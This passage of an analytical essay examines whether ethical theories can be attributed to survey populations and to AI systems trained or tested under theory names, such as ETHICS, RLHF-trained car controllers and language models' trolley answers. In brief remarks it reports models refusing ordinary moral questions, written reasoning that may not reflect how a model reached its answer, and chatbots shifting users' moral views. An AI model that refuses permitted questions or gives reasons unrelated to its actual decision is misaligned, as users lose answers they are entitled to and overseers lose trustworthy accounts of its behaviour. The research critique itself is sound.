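The minority always wins less than 30%, and its share shrinks as the disagreement becomes more serious. If people report their weights strategically, the majority can exaggerate its position to cancel out whatever the minority reports. When neither group would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

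These results come from a deliberately simple model. Members of real groups disagree with each other, and the Moral Machine's dilemmas aren't spread evenly in all directions. Visitors to its website are also unlikely to answer strategically, since they have nothing to gain. Any assessment of averaging also depends on the alternative. If these two groups voted on each case separately, the minority would never win. Feffer and colleagues note that taking the median of each weight has the same effect.

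They also consider choosing a person at random and following that person's weights. The minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would have a reason to lie. Critics think this leaves too much to chance for such momentous decisions. But for attributing a theory, it has an advantage over averaging, because the resulting rule is always one that somebody in the group holds.

### Adding and multiplying

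Choosing a pooling method also means making a moral assumption. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 each. Adding the utilities favours the first policy, by 11 to 10, whereas multiplying them favours the second, by 25 to 10. If both people are egoists who care only about their own utility, a researcher who adds their utilities will get the utilitarian answer because of the addition, so that answer isn't evidence about the egoists' moral views.

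Economists call the multiplicative rule the Nash product, after John Nash, who used it to model bargaining. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) treat the sum as the utilitarian way to combine people's interests and the product as a contractualist way, because the product represents an agreement between the parties. They tested which rule people prefer.

Participants in the United States read about three proposals from a health department, which would affect three equally large groups, and had to say which was the best compromise. The proposals would reduce the groups' waiting times, travel times or medical costs, or lengthen their lives. In one scenario, the first proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by \$51 for one group and \$1 for each of the others. The second cuts it by \$1 for the first group and \$101 for each of the other two, and the third cuts it by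 \$51 for everyone. The second proposal has the largest sum, 203 against 153 for the third, but the third has the largest product, 132,651 against 10,201 for the second.

For the main set of scenarios in which the rules disagreed, the researchers collected 216 answers in each of four conditions. When participants saw only the numbers, 116 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. In each condition with charts, between 145 and 165 matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. More answers matched the product even when the chart was designed to make the sums easy to compare. The answers given without charts are less reliable. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 of these answers matched it, compared with about 44 expected from guessing.

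The preference for the product in these scenarios looks robust, but it isn't clearly a preference for contractualism. As Moore and colleagues point out, multiplying the benefits always gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. A utilitarian who thinks the first few dollars do people much more good than later ones could therefore choose the third proposal because it produces more well-being. If well-being is the logarithm of the saving, the third proposal scores 11.8 and the second 9.2. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse-off, could make the same choice. The question's wording may also have influenced the answers, because "best compromise" suggests a proposal every group could accept, which isn't necessarily the one that does the most good.

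How often the two rules disagree depends on their inputs. Moore and colleagues found disagreements in about 17% of health scenarios with randomly drawn benefits, but in only 0.8% of those where every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. In the Moral Machine data, the rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases, so replacing the sum with the product would seldom change the website's pooled verdicts.

### Is one culture more utilitarian than another?

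Comparisons between countries also rely on pooled answers. In the 42-country study by Awad and colleagues, Switch, Loop and Footbridge ranked in the same order of acceptance in every country, but the rates of acceptance varied considerably. People were less willing to accept sacrifices in countries with low relational mobility, where it's harder to leave existing relationships and form new ones. The researchers suggest that rejecting a sacrifice may signal that one is a trustworthy partner. In a 45-country study that Bence Bago and colleagues reported in 2022, people in all three cultural clusters (Eastern, Southern and Western) were more reluctant to accept a sacrifice that required personal force. The researchers found no strong association between people's judgements and how individualistic or collectivistic they were.

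If we call countries with higher rates of acceptance "more utilitarian", their ranking can depend on the number of lives at stake. Suppose that everyone in country X accepts a sacrifice that saves at least ten people, while in country Y half the people accept one that saves at least two and the other half never accept any. If the sacrifice would save five people, half the people in Y accept it and nobody in X does. If it would save 50, everyone in X accepts it and the rate in Y is still 50%. The cases in the 42-country study always had five lives against one, so we can't tell from them whether the ranking of real countries would reverse in this way.

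Both studies also contain evidence against calling any of the populations utilitarian. Personal force affected judgements in every cluster, even though it doesn't change how many people die. Judgements in all the countries seem to depart from utilitarianism in this way, but the countries differ in how often people accept sacrifices. "People in this country accepted the sacrifice in Footbridge more often" describes that difference without suggesting anything more.

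An association between countries may not hold within them. Even if people in countries with low relational mobility reject more sacrifices, the people in each country who find it hardest to form new relationships need not be the ones who reject the most sacrifices. The association could also arise because the websites drew different kinds of visitors in different countries, such as mostly students in one and a cross-section of the population in another.

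Some researchers treat each country as a single judge. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a study of collective decision-making, turns the Moral Machine data into 137 voters, one per country, each with its own list of 24 weights. It leaves out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete answers and those whose model correctly predicts less than 50% of the answers used to fit it. Random guessing would get about 50% right, so passing the accuracy test is no evidence that a country has a unified outlook. Treating each country as one judge is reasonable for testing voting methods, but not for learning what people in those countries believe.

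Kim and colleagues, who criticize models that pool answers by region, don't object to summarizing cultural preferences as long as nobody draws moral conclusions from the summary. But they doubt that the Moral Machine summarizes those preferences accurately, because it leaves out race and ethnicity and so can't detect widespread prejudices about them. A population could look impartial in its answers only because none of the questions mentioned the groups it is biased against.

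### Describing people who disagree

The most direct remedy is to fit models to individuals and report how they vary, but this requires many more answers per person than most surveys collect. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared organisations that might receive donated food. Many made up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. These models are much better evidence about each person than a model based on 14 clicks, though they cover far fewer people.

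A researcher who can't collect more answers can assume that individuals' weights come from a common distribution, as Richard Kim, Max Kleiman-Weiner and their colleagues did with the Moral Machine data. This improves predictions by using everyone's answers to estimate each person's weights. But it also pulls the estimates for people with few answers towards the average, so it may hide the unusual views that pooling tends to miss.

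A mixture model is a compromise between one rule for everyone and one for each person. It assumes that the population contains a few types of people, each with its own rule, and estimates the rules and the size of each type together. Given several answers from each person, a mixture of five types could recover the five thresholds. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest using a mixture to make their summary more accurate, but it would be harder to turn into a single decision. The types also may not be real, because the researcher chooses how many the model has. A model with five types would still produce five if people's thresholds varied smoothly from 2 to 50.

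Reporting the disagreement avoids some of these problems. "Twenty per cent accept the sacrifice at each threshold and 20% never do" is as short as "the population makes graded trade-offs", and it is true. A study with too little data for such a statement can at least report how many people gave each combination of answers, such as accepting the sacrifice in Switch but not in Footbridge.

### Groups that hold views of their own

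A group may still hold a theory. List and Pettit discuss a political party that promises tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June. When it considers in September whether to cut spending elsewhere, its members and the public will expect an answer that fits its earlier promises, so it must either accept the cuts or revise one of the promises. Courts, churches and promotions committees are under similar pressure to give reasons and stick to them.

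A group that responds to this pressure may reach conclusions that its members reject. If the employees in the earlier example had agreed to vote on the three conditions and accept whatever followed, the company would have bought the safety device although every employee opposed it. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right, partly because the group's attitudes on each question are not a simple function of its members' attitudes. The group's judgements still depend on what its members think and do, so this doesn't require a mysterious group mind, but working out what the group will conclude requires looking at its procedures and past commitments.

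A hospital ethics committee could therefore hold a utilitarian view about allocating ventilators even if none of its members were utilitarians. Suppose the members can't agree on a theory and settle on the principle of saving as many years of life as possible. They apply it to new patients, overturn decisions that conflict with it, and defend it to families who complain. The claim of guidance would be true of this committee, because the principle produces its decisions. The claim of acceptance would also be true in a sense, since the committee has adopted the principle. Someone who thinks only conscious beings can have beliefs might prefer to say that the members have agreed to act as if the principle were true, but this dispute makes little difference to what the committee will do.

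Visitors to a survey website never meet, and they have no procedure for adopting or giving up a principle. If their pooled answers are "yes, yes, no", nobody in the sample has to withdraw one of them. The sample also has no settled membership, because it includes whoever visited before the researchers downloaded the data.

The averaged rule is a harder case because it is consistent in at least one respect. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that removing losing options never changes which option it selects, whereas in many voting systems it can. The rule would also determine real decisions if a manufacturer installed it in cars. But its consistency comes from the researchers' choice of method. The visitors said whom they would spare in 13 or so dilemmas and never agreed to be bound by an average. A manufacturer that adopted the rule and took responsibility for its results would be a much better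 candidate for holding the view it expresses than the visitors as a group.

A country can have a view in this sense through institutions that speak for it. For example, the members of the German ethics commission worked out their rule against choosing victims by age together and could be asked to defend it. The Moral Machine visitors' preference for sparing the young, by contrast, is an average of separate answers.

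## Do models trained under a theory's name learn that theory?

Instead of averaging strangers' answers, a car manufacturer could choose a theory and train a system to follow it. Training needs examples with correct answers, so somebody first has to turn the theory into a task. The system then learns whatever helps it give those answers, which may be the theory's verdicts or a much simpler rule that happens to agree with them on the examples.

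### The ETHICS tasks

The best-known tasks of this kind are in ETHICS, the test set whose deontology items Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin criticised. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to measure what language models know about basic moral concepts. It has over 130,000 examples in five categories: justice, commonsense morality and three named after theories.

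In the utilitarianism task, the model reads two short scenarios and ranks them by how pleasant they are for the person in them. Eating an apple, for example, should rank above eating a laundry detergent capsule. The deontology task has two parts. In one, someone makes a request, such as asking a friend to walk the dog, and the model judges whether an excuse is reasonable. In the other, it judges whether a supposed duty comes with a role, such as being a teacher. In the virtue ethics task, the model judges whether someone's behaviour displays a given character trait.

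For the utilitarianism task, the model learns to give each scenario $s$ a number $U(s)$, and ranks scenarios with the same logistic formula as the models of the Moral Machine, but here the number represents one person's pleasure. "I spent my bonus on a weekend at a spa" probably describes a more pleasant experience for the speaker than "I gave my bonus to a malaria charity and stayed at home", but the donation probably does more good. An agent that always chose the scenario with the higher $U$ would therefore be an egoist.

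A utilitarian would have to add up such numbers for everyone affected, but the task covers only one person. As Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin point out, it also equates well-being with pleasantness, which only hedonistic utilitarians do. A Kantian who was good at guessing what people enjoy could get every item right.

A model trained on this task might still rate pulling the lever higher in a trolley case, perhaps because a description with fewer deaths sounds less unpleasant. That would look utilitarian, but the training items are about how pleasant a situation is for one person, so a model can do well on them without learning to count the people affected.

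### How good are the labels?

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random items from each of the three theory categories. They disagreed with the original labels on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. They thought 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of the deontology items needed more context. Another 18% of the deontology items required only knowledge of what is physically impossible.

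*JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) describes a Japanese version of the test with a similar item. Someone asks you to wash your hands, and you reply that there is no washroom. This is a good excuse, but recognising it takes little moral insight. The principle behind it, that nobody has to do the impossible, is a moral one, but nearly every theory accepts it, so the item doesn't test deontology in particular.

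The 19% figure is harder to interpret, because philosophers aren't experts on what is pleasant. Takeshita and Rzepka measured agreement among their Japanese annotators with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.18 for the utilitarianism task and between 0.59 and 0.78 for the others. They think the low figure reflects people's different ideas of well-being, and they dropped examples with split votes. Some of the disagreement over the English labels could have the same cause, in which case many of the disputed pairs have no correct answer.

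Comparing scores between categories can also mislead. In the Japanese test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 93% on utilitarianism and 45% on virtue ethics. But a model gets credit for a virtue item only if it correctly judges every trait listed for it, so random guessing scores about 3%, compared with 50% on the utilitarianism task. The 3% implies five traits per item. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, it judged about 85% of individual traits correctly ($0.85^5 \approx 0.44$), so most of the gap comes from the scoring.

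### Topics and structures

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin's main objection to ETHICS would still apply if its labels were better. ETHICS gives each theory a topic: pleasantness for utilitarianism, rules for deontology and character for virtue ethics. They argue that structure, rather than topic, distinguishes the theories. Rule utilitarians, for example, care about rules as much as deontologists do, but they choose the rules by their consequences.

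A rule utilitarian might say that teachers have a duty to mark homework because people are better off if teachers generally do it. A Kantian might say that the duty exists because the teacher agreed to do it, and a virtue ethicist might say that it exists because a conscientious teacher would do it. All three recognise the duty, so a model's recognising it too is no evidence that it has learned any of their theories.

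One could test whether a model has learned a theory's structure by asking what would happen to a teacher's duty to mark work if marking turned out to do pupils no good. A rule utilitarian would lose her original reason for the duty, though she might still have a rule about keeping agreements. A Kantian's reason would be unaffected. The model's answers to many such variations would be better evidence of a theory than its answers to any number of questions about what duties teachers have.

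Hendrycks and colleagues could defend the test well by replying that they set out to test knowledge of moral concepts, which anyone needs in order to apply any of these theories. On this reading, a high deontology score means that a model can predict which excuses people accept, and that ability would be useful to a utilitarian as well.

### Training a car to be utilitarian

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) names decision-making systems after ethical theories. Its "head" is a component for a self-driving car that takes over when braking can't prevent a collision. It chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right.

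They wrote 200 collision scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and described each to the system in 40 numbers, including the vehicle's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. Each scenario has two labels. The "utilitarian" label is the option that hits the fewest pedestrians. That option is to stay on course in 60 scenarios, swerve left in 100 and swerve right in 40. The "Kantian" label is always to stay on course.

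A car that couldn't steer would therefore score 100% as a Kantian. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the Kantian condition as a check that their training software works, not as evidence that the system learned Kantian reasoning. But the label isn't a plausible account of Kant's verdicts either. If five people were ahead and the next lane was empty, a car following it would run over the five people. The paper also has an optional "Kantian" penalty for swerving into pedestrians, which would permit swerving into the empty lane, so its two versions of Kantianism conflict. A pedestrian who dies because the car swerved into his lane is also like the person on the side track in Switch, since his death is a side effect and doesn't help to save anyone.

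The "utilitarian" label is a version of the "fewest deaths" theory that counts collisions instead of deaths and leaves out the passengers. It gives the same verdict whether the car has one passenger or four, whatever happens to them.

The main experiment used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training language models. Two raters compared pairs of simulated drives and chose the more ethically appropriate one. A *reward model* then learned to score each drive so that the scores, used in the same logistic formula, predicted the raters' choices. The system trained for two million steps to maximise its reward. The learned scores contributed 70% of the reward and fixed safety rules the other 30%. An explicit utilitarian penalty for hitting pedestrians was switched off by default.

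The resulting system matched the utilitarian label in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the system directly on a reward from the simulated environment, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The table compares these results with some simple strategies, whose figures follow from the label distribution.

| Strategy | Agreement with the "utilitarian" labels |
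|---|---|
| Always stay on course | 30% |
| Choose at random | 33% |
| System trained with human feedback | 42.5% |
| Always swerve left | 50% |
| System trained without human feedback | 90.3% at its peak |
| Choose the direction with the fewest pedestrians | 100% |

The system's input included the number of pedestrians in each direction, so it only had to learn which of three numbers was smallest. Mbrice and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the 90.3% result that utilitarianism is learnable.

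### Ethics "as humans live it"

They say that the system that did badly had faithfully learned what the raters rewarded, which was self-sacrifice and inaction over minimising casualties. They conclude that human feedback teaches ethics "as humans live it" instead of as philosophers define it.

The errors don't fit this explanation very well. The system never swerved left, although that was the right answer in half of all scenarios. A score of 42.5% is 17 out of 40, so if the test scenarios had the same mix of labels, the system was right in 17 of the 20 that didn't call for swerving left. Raters who disliked redirecting harm should have been as reluctant to reward swerving right, yet the system did swerve right. Unless the scenarios differed in some important way between the two sides, the absence of left swerves looks more like a training failure than a moral preference. Self-sacrifice doesn't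 explain the errors any better, because the labels leave out passengers, so a car that sacrificed its passengers to avoid pedestrians would usually have matched the labels.

The recovery without human feedback shows that the problem came from the feedback stage, but that stage includes the reward model as well as the raters. A caption in the paper describes the reward model as overfitting to "human preference noise", meaning it learned accidental features of the ratings. If that is right, the system may not have learned even these two raters' ethics.

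Suppose, however, that both raters clearly preferred inaction. They came from a college population and had never studied utilitarianism or Kant. Even if they were a random sample of humanity, and a fraction $p$ of people shared their preference, both would have it with probability $p^2$. This is still 5% when $p$ is about 0.22, so the result would be compatible with a preference that more than three-quarters of people lack. Thousands more comparisons from the same two people wouldn't show how common the preference is. The millions of visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare larger groups and only slightly preferred to stay on course.

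Mbrice and colleagues correctly say in their methods section that their findings are about what these two raters preferred, but such findings don't support the conclusion in their abstract. Choosing between simulated drives is also another kind of survey answer rather than a way of practising ethics.

A simpler reason the system wasn't utilitarian is that its main source of reward was raters' answers about which drive was more ethically appropriate, not which was more utilitarian. The researchers compared the system with utilitarian labels afterwards, but that is no reason to expect it to match them.

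### MoralReason

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a language model on its reasoning as well as its choices. They started with 680 scenarios from an existing dataset, chosen because human annotators had disagreed about them. Each has two possible actions. In one scenario, you can kill or spare a wounded enemy who can't fight now but will soon be able to.

They define a moral framework as a set of approved actions. To build each set, they told Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist and then choose an action. "Utilitarian" here therefore means whatever Claude chose when told to reason as a utilitarian. Claude chose to kill the wounded enemy as a utilitarian and to spare him in the other two roles, but a real utilitarian might worry about what would happen in future wars if soldiers killed the wounded.

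An and Du kept the 171 scenarios in which the frameworks disagreed, using 119 for training and 50 for testing. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on each framework. The reward was 3 points for an approved action, −1 for the other action and −3 for an unclear decision. Words from a list associated with the framework earned a bonus of 0.3 points each, up to 2 points.

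The word bonus can't make a wrong choice score higher than a right one. The wrong action with every bonus scores $-1 + 2 = 1$ point, and the right action with no bonus scores 3. But the right action scores 5 if the model also uses the theory's vocabulary, even if those words have nothing to do with the choice. So if the trained model talks about the greater good, that is weak evidence that it considered the greater good.

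An and Du's alignment score doesn't count words. For each framework $f$, they first calculate $s^f$, which is roughly the share of scenarios in which the model chose that framework's action. They then convert the three shares into scores that add up to 1:

$$\tilde s^{\,f} = \frac{e^{s^f/\tau}}{\sum_{f'} e^{s^{f'}/\tau}}.$$

The parameter $\tau$ determines how much the formula magnifies differences between the shares. For the utilitarian copy, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964, while the deontological and virtue scores fell to 0.014 and 0.022. For the deontological copy, the target score rose from 0.207 to 0.657.

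A score of 0.964 doesn't mean that the model chose the utilitarian action 96.4% of the time. An and Du don't state the value of $\tau$, and very different patterns of choice give the same score:

| $\tau$ | Utilitarian actions | Deontological actions | Virtue actions | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 38% | 42% | 0.964 |
| 0.05 | 65% | 44% | 46% | 0.964 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because at least two of the three frameworks always agree when there are only two actions. An and Du also report each copy's best score on the test scenarios at any point in training, which favours lucky results. The deontological copy peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

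Still, on scenarios it hadn't trained on, the utilitarian copy's choices clearly moved towards Claude's utilitarian choices. It therefore learned more than vocabulary, but it may not have learned to compare outcomes. In An and Du's examples, the first action follows a familiar rule, such as refusing to kill, and the second breaks it. They report that the utilitarian label was the second action 41.3% of the time, and the deontological label 25.1%. If these rates cover all 680 scenarios, the 16.2-point difference must come entirely from the quarter of scenarios in which the frameworks disagree. The utilitarian answer would then be the second action in at least 64% of those. A model that had only learned to choose the second option, or to break the rule, would get its highest score for utilitarianism.

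Changing the facts would help distinguish these possibilities. If the wounded enemy will never fight again, killing him saves nobody, so a model that compares outcomes should spare him, while one that has learned to break the rule will still kill him. The order of the two options should also vary at random.

Training on virtue ethics failed. The model began with a virtue score of 0.586, its highest for any framework, and the score only fell during training. An and Du suggest that training didn't help because the model already favoured virtue ethics. But 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement, and an initial preference doesn't explain why the score fell. The preference may also have been slight. If $\tau$ was 0.1, the model chose the virtue action in only about five more of the 50 scenarios than the utilitarian or deontological one. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*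 (2025), a survey of the field, describes concrete implementations of virtue ethics as still in their infancy. They may be difficult partly because a list of approved actions leaves out most of what virtue ethicists care about.

### Chatbots with moral principles

To study persuasion, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built a deontological and a utilitarian chatbot on GPT-4o and asked people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of them. They report that both chatbots reliably gave responses in line with the intended principles in a validation study, and leave the details to a supplement. This supports the claim that the responses agreed with the principles, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would apply its principles to questions unlike the ones in the validation study, such as how much of one's income to give away.

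The chatbots argued in different directions. The researchers measured people's inclinations with process dissociation, which gives separate scores for concern about outcomes ($U$) and aversion to harm ($D$). In the first experiment, with 124 people, those who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored about one standard deviation higher on $U$ than those who had talked to the deontological chatbot, who scored 0.9 higher on $D$. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.73 and 0.53.

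Lyu and colleagues think that people internalised the arguments, but the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed with the chatbot. Like Nina, who learned her verdicts one by one, some participants may simply have remembered what they had concluded about the crying baby. The researchers chose the two-week gap to reduce such effects, but new dilemmas would have been a better test.

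Their second experiment, with 274 Americans, did include new questions about 11 proposed policies, including compulsory vaccination, restrictions on owning firearms, legal euthanasia and the torture of terrorists. The deontological chatbot raised people's $D$ scores, and according to the statistical analysis this made them less willing to vote for each policy. The utilitarian chatbot's effect on $U$ had no significant influence on their views of any policy.

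A Kantian has an obvious reason to oppose torture, but it's hard to think of a duty that counts against all 11 policies. A general reluctance to approve anything new would explain the results more simply. Lyu and colleagues had predicted something similar, because they thought deontological reasoning makes people wary of taking part in actions that might be wrong. But since $D$ combines respect for moral norms with a preference for doing nothing, the chatbot may mainly have taught people that preference.

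The control group in the second experiment didn't talk to any chatbot, so we can't tell what the added principles contributed beyond GPT-4o's usual arguments. This matters especially for the utilitarian version, because *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) found that ordinary GPT-4o gave "utilitarian" responses 99% of the time when asked whether an act was morally permissible instead of "Should I…?"

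### Naming the target

Researchers could defend all these names as descriptions of their aims. We call a class a French class even if its students don't speak any French yet. Similarly, "the utilitarian model" could just mean the model trained on utilitarian labels, and the name is a convenient way to distinguish it from the others in an experiment.

Using a theory's name for the training target is harmless if the target follows from the theory in the cases used, and if researchers report separately how closely the model matched it. An and Du's names mostly meet these conditions, as long as readers know that the target was a list of Claude's choices. Meeting them doesn't justify the claim that models can "internalize" moral frameworks, because that claim is about what the model learned. Lyu and colleagues' finding about persuasion depends little on the names, because it requires only that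 the two chatbots argued differently.

The defence doesn't work for the Ethical Decision Head. Kant's theory doesn't imply that cars should always stay on course, so "Kantian" is the wrong name even for the target. In the experiment with human feedback, the main target was the preferences of two raters, so "utilitarian" is the wrong name too. "Stays on course" and "trained on two people's preferences" would have been accurate and almost as short. Accurate names matter more once people outside the laboratory discuss which theory cars should follow. A voter might prefer "Kantian" cars because she doesn't want anyone to treat her merely as a means, without knowing that these cars never steer around pedestrians.

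## Do a language model's answers and reasons show which theory it follows?

Developers rarely train a general-purpose language model to follow a particular ethical theory. If such a model has a moral outlook, that outlook comes from ordinary text and from people's ratings of the model's responses, so researchers have to infer it from what the model writes. Most have studied the model's answers, and some have begun to study the reasons it gives for them.

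### Answers to the Oxford scale

An early subject was Delphi, which the research institute AllenAI released in 2021. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, some of them from ETHICS, and it labelled new situations good, bad or discretionary. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) rewrote the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale as situations for Delphi to judge. Delphi agreed with every statement about impartial beneficence and none about instrumental harm. In early tests with another questionnaire, it had agreed with every statement, so a general tendency to agree might explain its answers about beneficence, but it can't explain its answers about instrumental harm.

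Fraser and colleagues also show that some verdicts tell us little about which theory a model follows. Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. A utilitarian and a deontologist would probably both agree with this ranking, although the utilitarian thinks the first act is right and the deontologist thinks both acts are wrong.

In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) gave the Oxford scale to 15 language models from 2023 and 2024. The order and numbering of the options can influence a model's answer, so they wrote six versions of the instructions, including reversed scales, and asked each question ten times per version. A model that always chose the last option would score 7 on one version and 1 on its reverse, for an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. The researchers discarded five of their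 30 measurements because the answers varied too much. Three of the five had standard deviations above 2.5, so those models may hardly have been responding to the statements.

The table gives average scores for six of the models and for the 282 lay people in the original study of the scale. A score of 4 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
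|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Ten of the 14 usable scores for impartial beneficence were significantly above the lay average, and nine of the 11 for instrumental harm were significantly below it. The researchers found a similar pattern when they tested nine of the models on 90 new statements written by GPT-4 and checked by three experts. They call the pattern an "artificial morality" that matches neither the lay sample nor any particular theory.

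This pattern clearly isn't utilitarian, since anyone who accepts only the generous half of the theory rejects the part that conflicts most sharply with ordinary morality. It also differs from the lay average, which is slightly below the midpoint on both halves. But some people lean this way, particularly those with more empathy, and a Kantian who believes in a demanding duty to help strangers might too. GPT-4's score for instrumental harm is only about one standard deviation below the lay average. If lay scores follow a bell curve, around 15% of people score lower.

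Three of the most capable models in the study, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, also don't show the pattern. They mostly disagreed with both kinds of statement. Marraffini and colleagues note that larger models resemble lay people more. This is true for beneficence, but GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected instrumental harm much more strongly than lay people did. Even in 2024, it would therefore have been inaccurate to attribute the pattern to language models in general.

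### When the wording decides

Trolley answers have similar problems. An earlier study reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, and raised the question of whether better reasoning was making models more utilitarian. Himmelreich repeated the test with four OpenAI models and several wordings. In Switch, GPT-4o's low rate of utilitarian answers came from refusals to answer when the question began "Should I…?". With neutral wordings, all four models gave utilitarian answers. In Footbridge, the reasoning models tended to give more utilitarian answers than the others, but they often refused to answer.

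Refusals matter because a researcher may count them as non-utilitarian answers. If a model refuses 60% of the time and otherwise always favours diverting the trolley, this method gives it a "utilitarian rate" of 40%. That rate can suggest a moderate attachment to deontology even though the model never said that diverting was wrong.

Newer models still have biases of this kind, though the size of the bias can depend on the reasoning setting. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates several sources of bias in yes-or-no moral answers. For Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off, the largest of three estimates was −0.32, where zero means no bias. With reasoning at its maximum, all three were within 0.023 of zero. A little reasoning may not reduce the bias, however. Claude Sonnet 5's estimates were all slightly further from zero at the low setting than with reasoning off, though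 the margins of error overlap.

Generalising from one setting to another is risky. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models' preferences among values are transitive, for example whether a model that puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above fairness also puts honesty above fairness. The method needs next-word probabilities, which are not available after a model has deliberated. The researchers therefore ran GPT-5.2 and four other models without reasoning, and had to leave out Claude. A ranking found this way might not hold when the models deliberate.

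Good answers can also fail to show which theory a model follows. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports scores out of 100 on criteria from three theories. GPT-5 averaged 93 for deontology, 85 for utilitarianism and 89 for virtue ethics, while humans averaged 77, 74 and 73. A solution that keeps a promise, helps everyone and shows good character will score well on all three. The better a model is at finding such solutions, the less its answers show about which theory it would follow if it had to choose between them.

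### Reasons before and after the answer

A model's stated reasons might distinguish between theories that recommend the same act. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, varying the victims' age, gender, status, fitness and number. They gave them to a wide range of models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. In one condition the model reasoned step by step before choosing whom to save, and in the other it chose first and then explained the choice.

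The researchers read about 100 responses and drew up a list of 16 reasons. They classified eight as consequentialist, including saving the most lives and saving people with more years to live, and eight as deontological, including equality, obeying the law and protecting the vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Flash then identified the reasons in each response. On a sample that people had also labelled, it achieved an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

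They report the share of reasons that were consequentialist minus the share that were deontological. The middle column of the table shows the averages converted back into shares. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for saving the larger group when the groups differ in size.

| Condition | Consequentialist share of reasons | Saving the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 52.6% | 0.79 |
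| Answer first | 61.5% | 0.64 |

In a study by Samway and colleagues, language models gave a larger share of consequentialist reasons after answering than before. Even before answering, slightly more than half of their reasons were consequentialist on average, so the study's conclusion that models favour deontological reasons at that stage is too strong. The topic of the dilemma made a bigger difference than whether the reasons came before or after the answer. When models reasoned first, 57% of their reasons were deontological in dilemmas about gender, compared with 32% in dilemmas about age.

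In the table, models that reasoned first gave fewer consequentialist reasons, yet they saved the larger group more often. The classification may partly explain this. It lists equality as a deontological reason, and models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save more people. But "every life counts equally, so save the five" is close to how a utilitarian would argue. A utilitarian might also protect vulnerable people because they have more to lose. The researchers acknowledge that some reasons could belong to either theory, and that their idea of consequentialism often covers only act utilitarianism.

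The two conditions also produced different choices, so the explanations were justifying different decisions. A choice to save one doctor instead of five criminals can't be justified as saving the most lives. The explanation will probably mention the doctor's future patients, which counts as a consequentialist reason. Testing whether models give different reasons when they explain after answering would require comparing reasons for the same choice in the same dilemma. Some positions are also missing from the data, because a model that refused to choose had to try again, up to ten times. A deontologist who thinks it is wrong to select a victim would want to refuse every time.

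### Could either text report what produced the answer?

If one theory guided a model in both conditions, asking for its reasons first should have changed whom it saved only by correcting mistakes. Samway and colleagues' results could reflect such corrections, but they could also mean that writing out reasons first makes the model choose by a different process.

A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the text so far, so only reasons written before the answer can help to cause it. Reasons written afterwards might still describe the cause correctly, just as a person can truthfully explain a decision they have already made. Samway and colleagues found that reasons given before the answer correlated more strongly with choices than reasons given after it, and they suggest that reasons given first are a more faithful guide to how models decide. However, their correlation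 compares different models. Models that mention the number of lives more often also save more people, but this doesn't show that mentioning it made any model do so. Samway and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that models don't always base their answers on the reasoning they write.

It is quite possible that neither text reports how the model reached its answer. A model might favour the doctor because stories usually portray doctors as admirable, write a paragraph about equality or future patients, and then give the answer it would have given anyway. The paragraph would then be evidence about how people defend such choices, since the model learned to write from people's writing.

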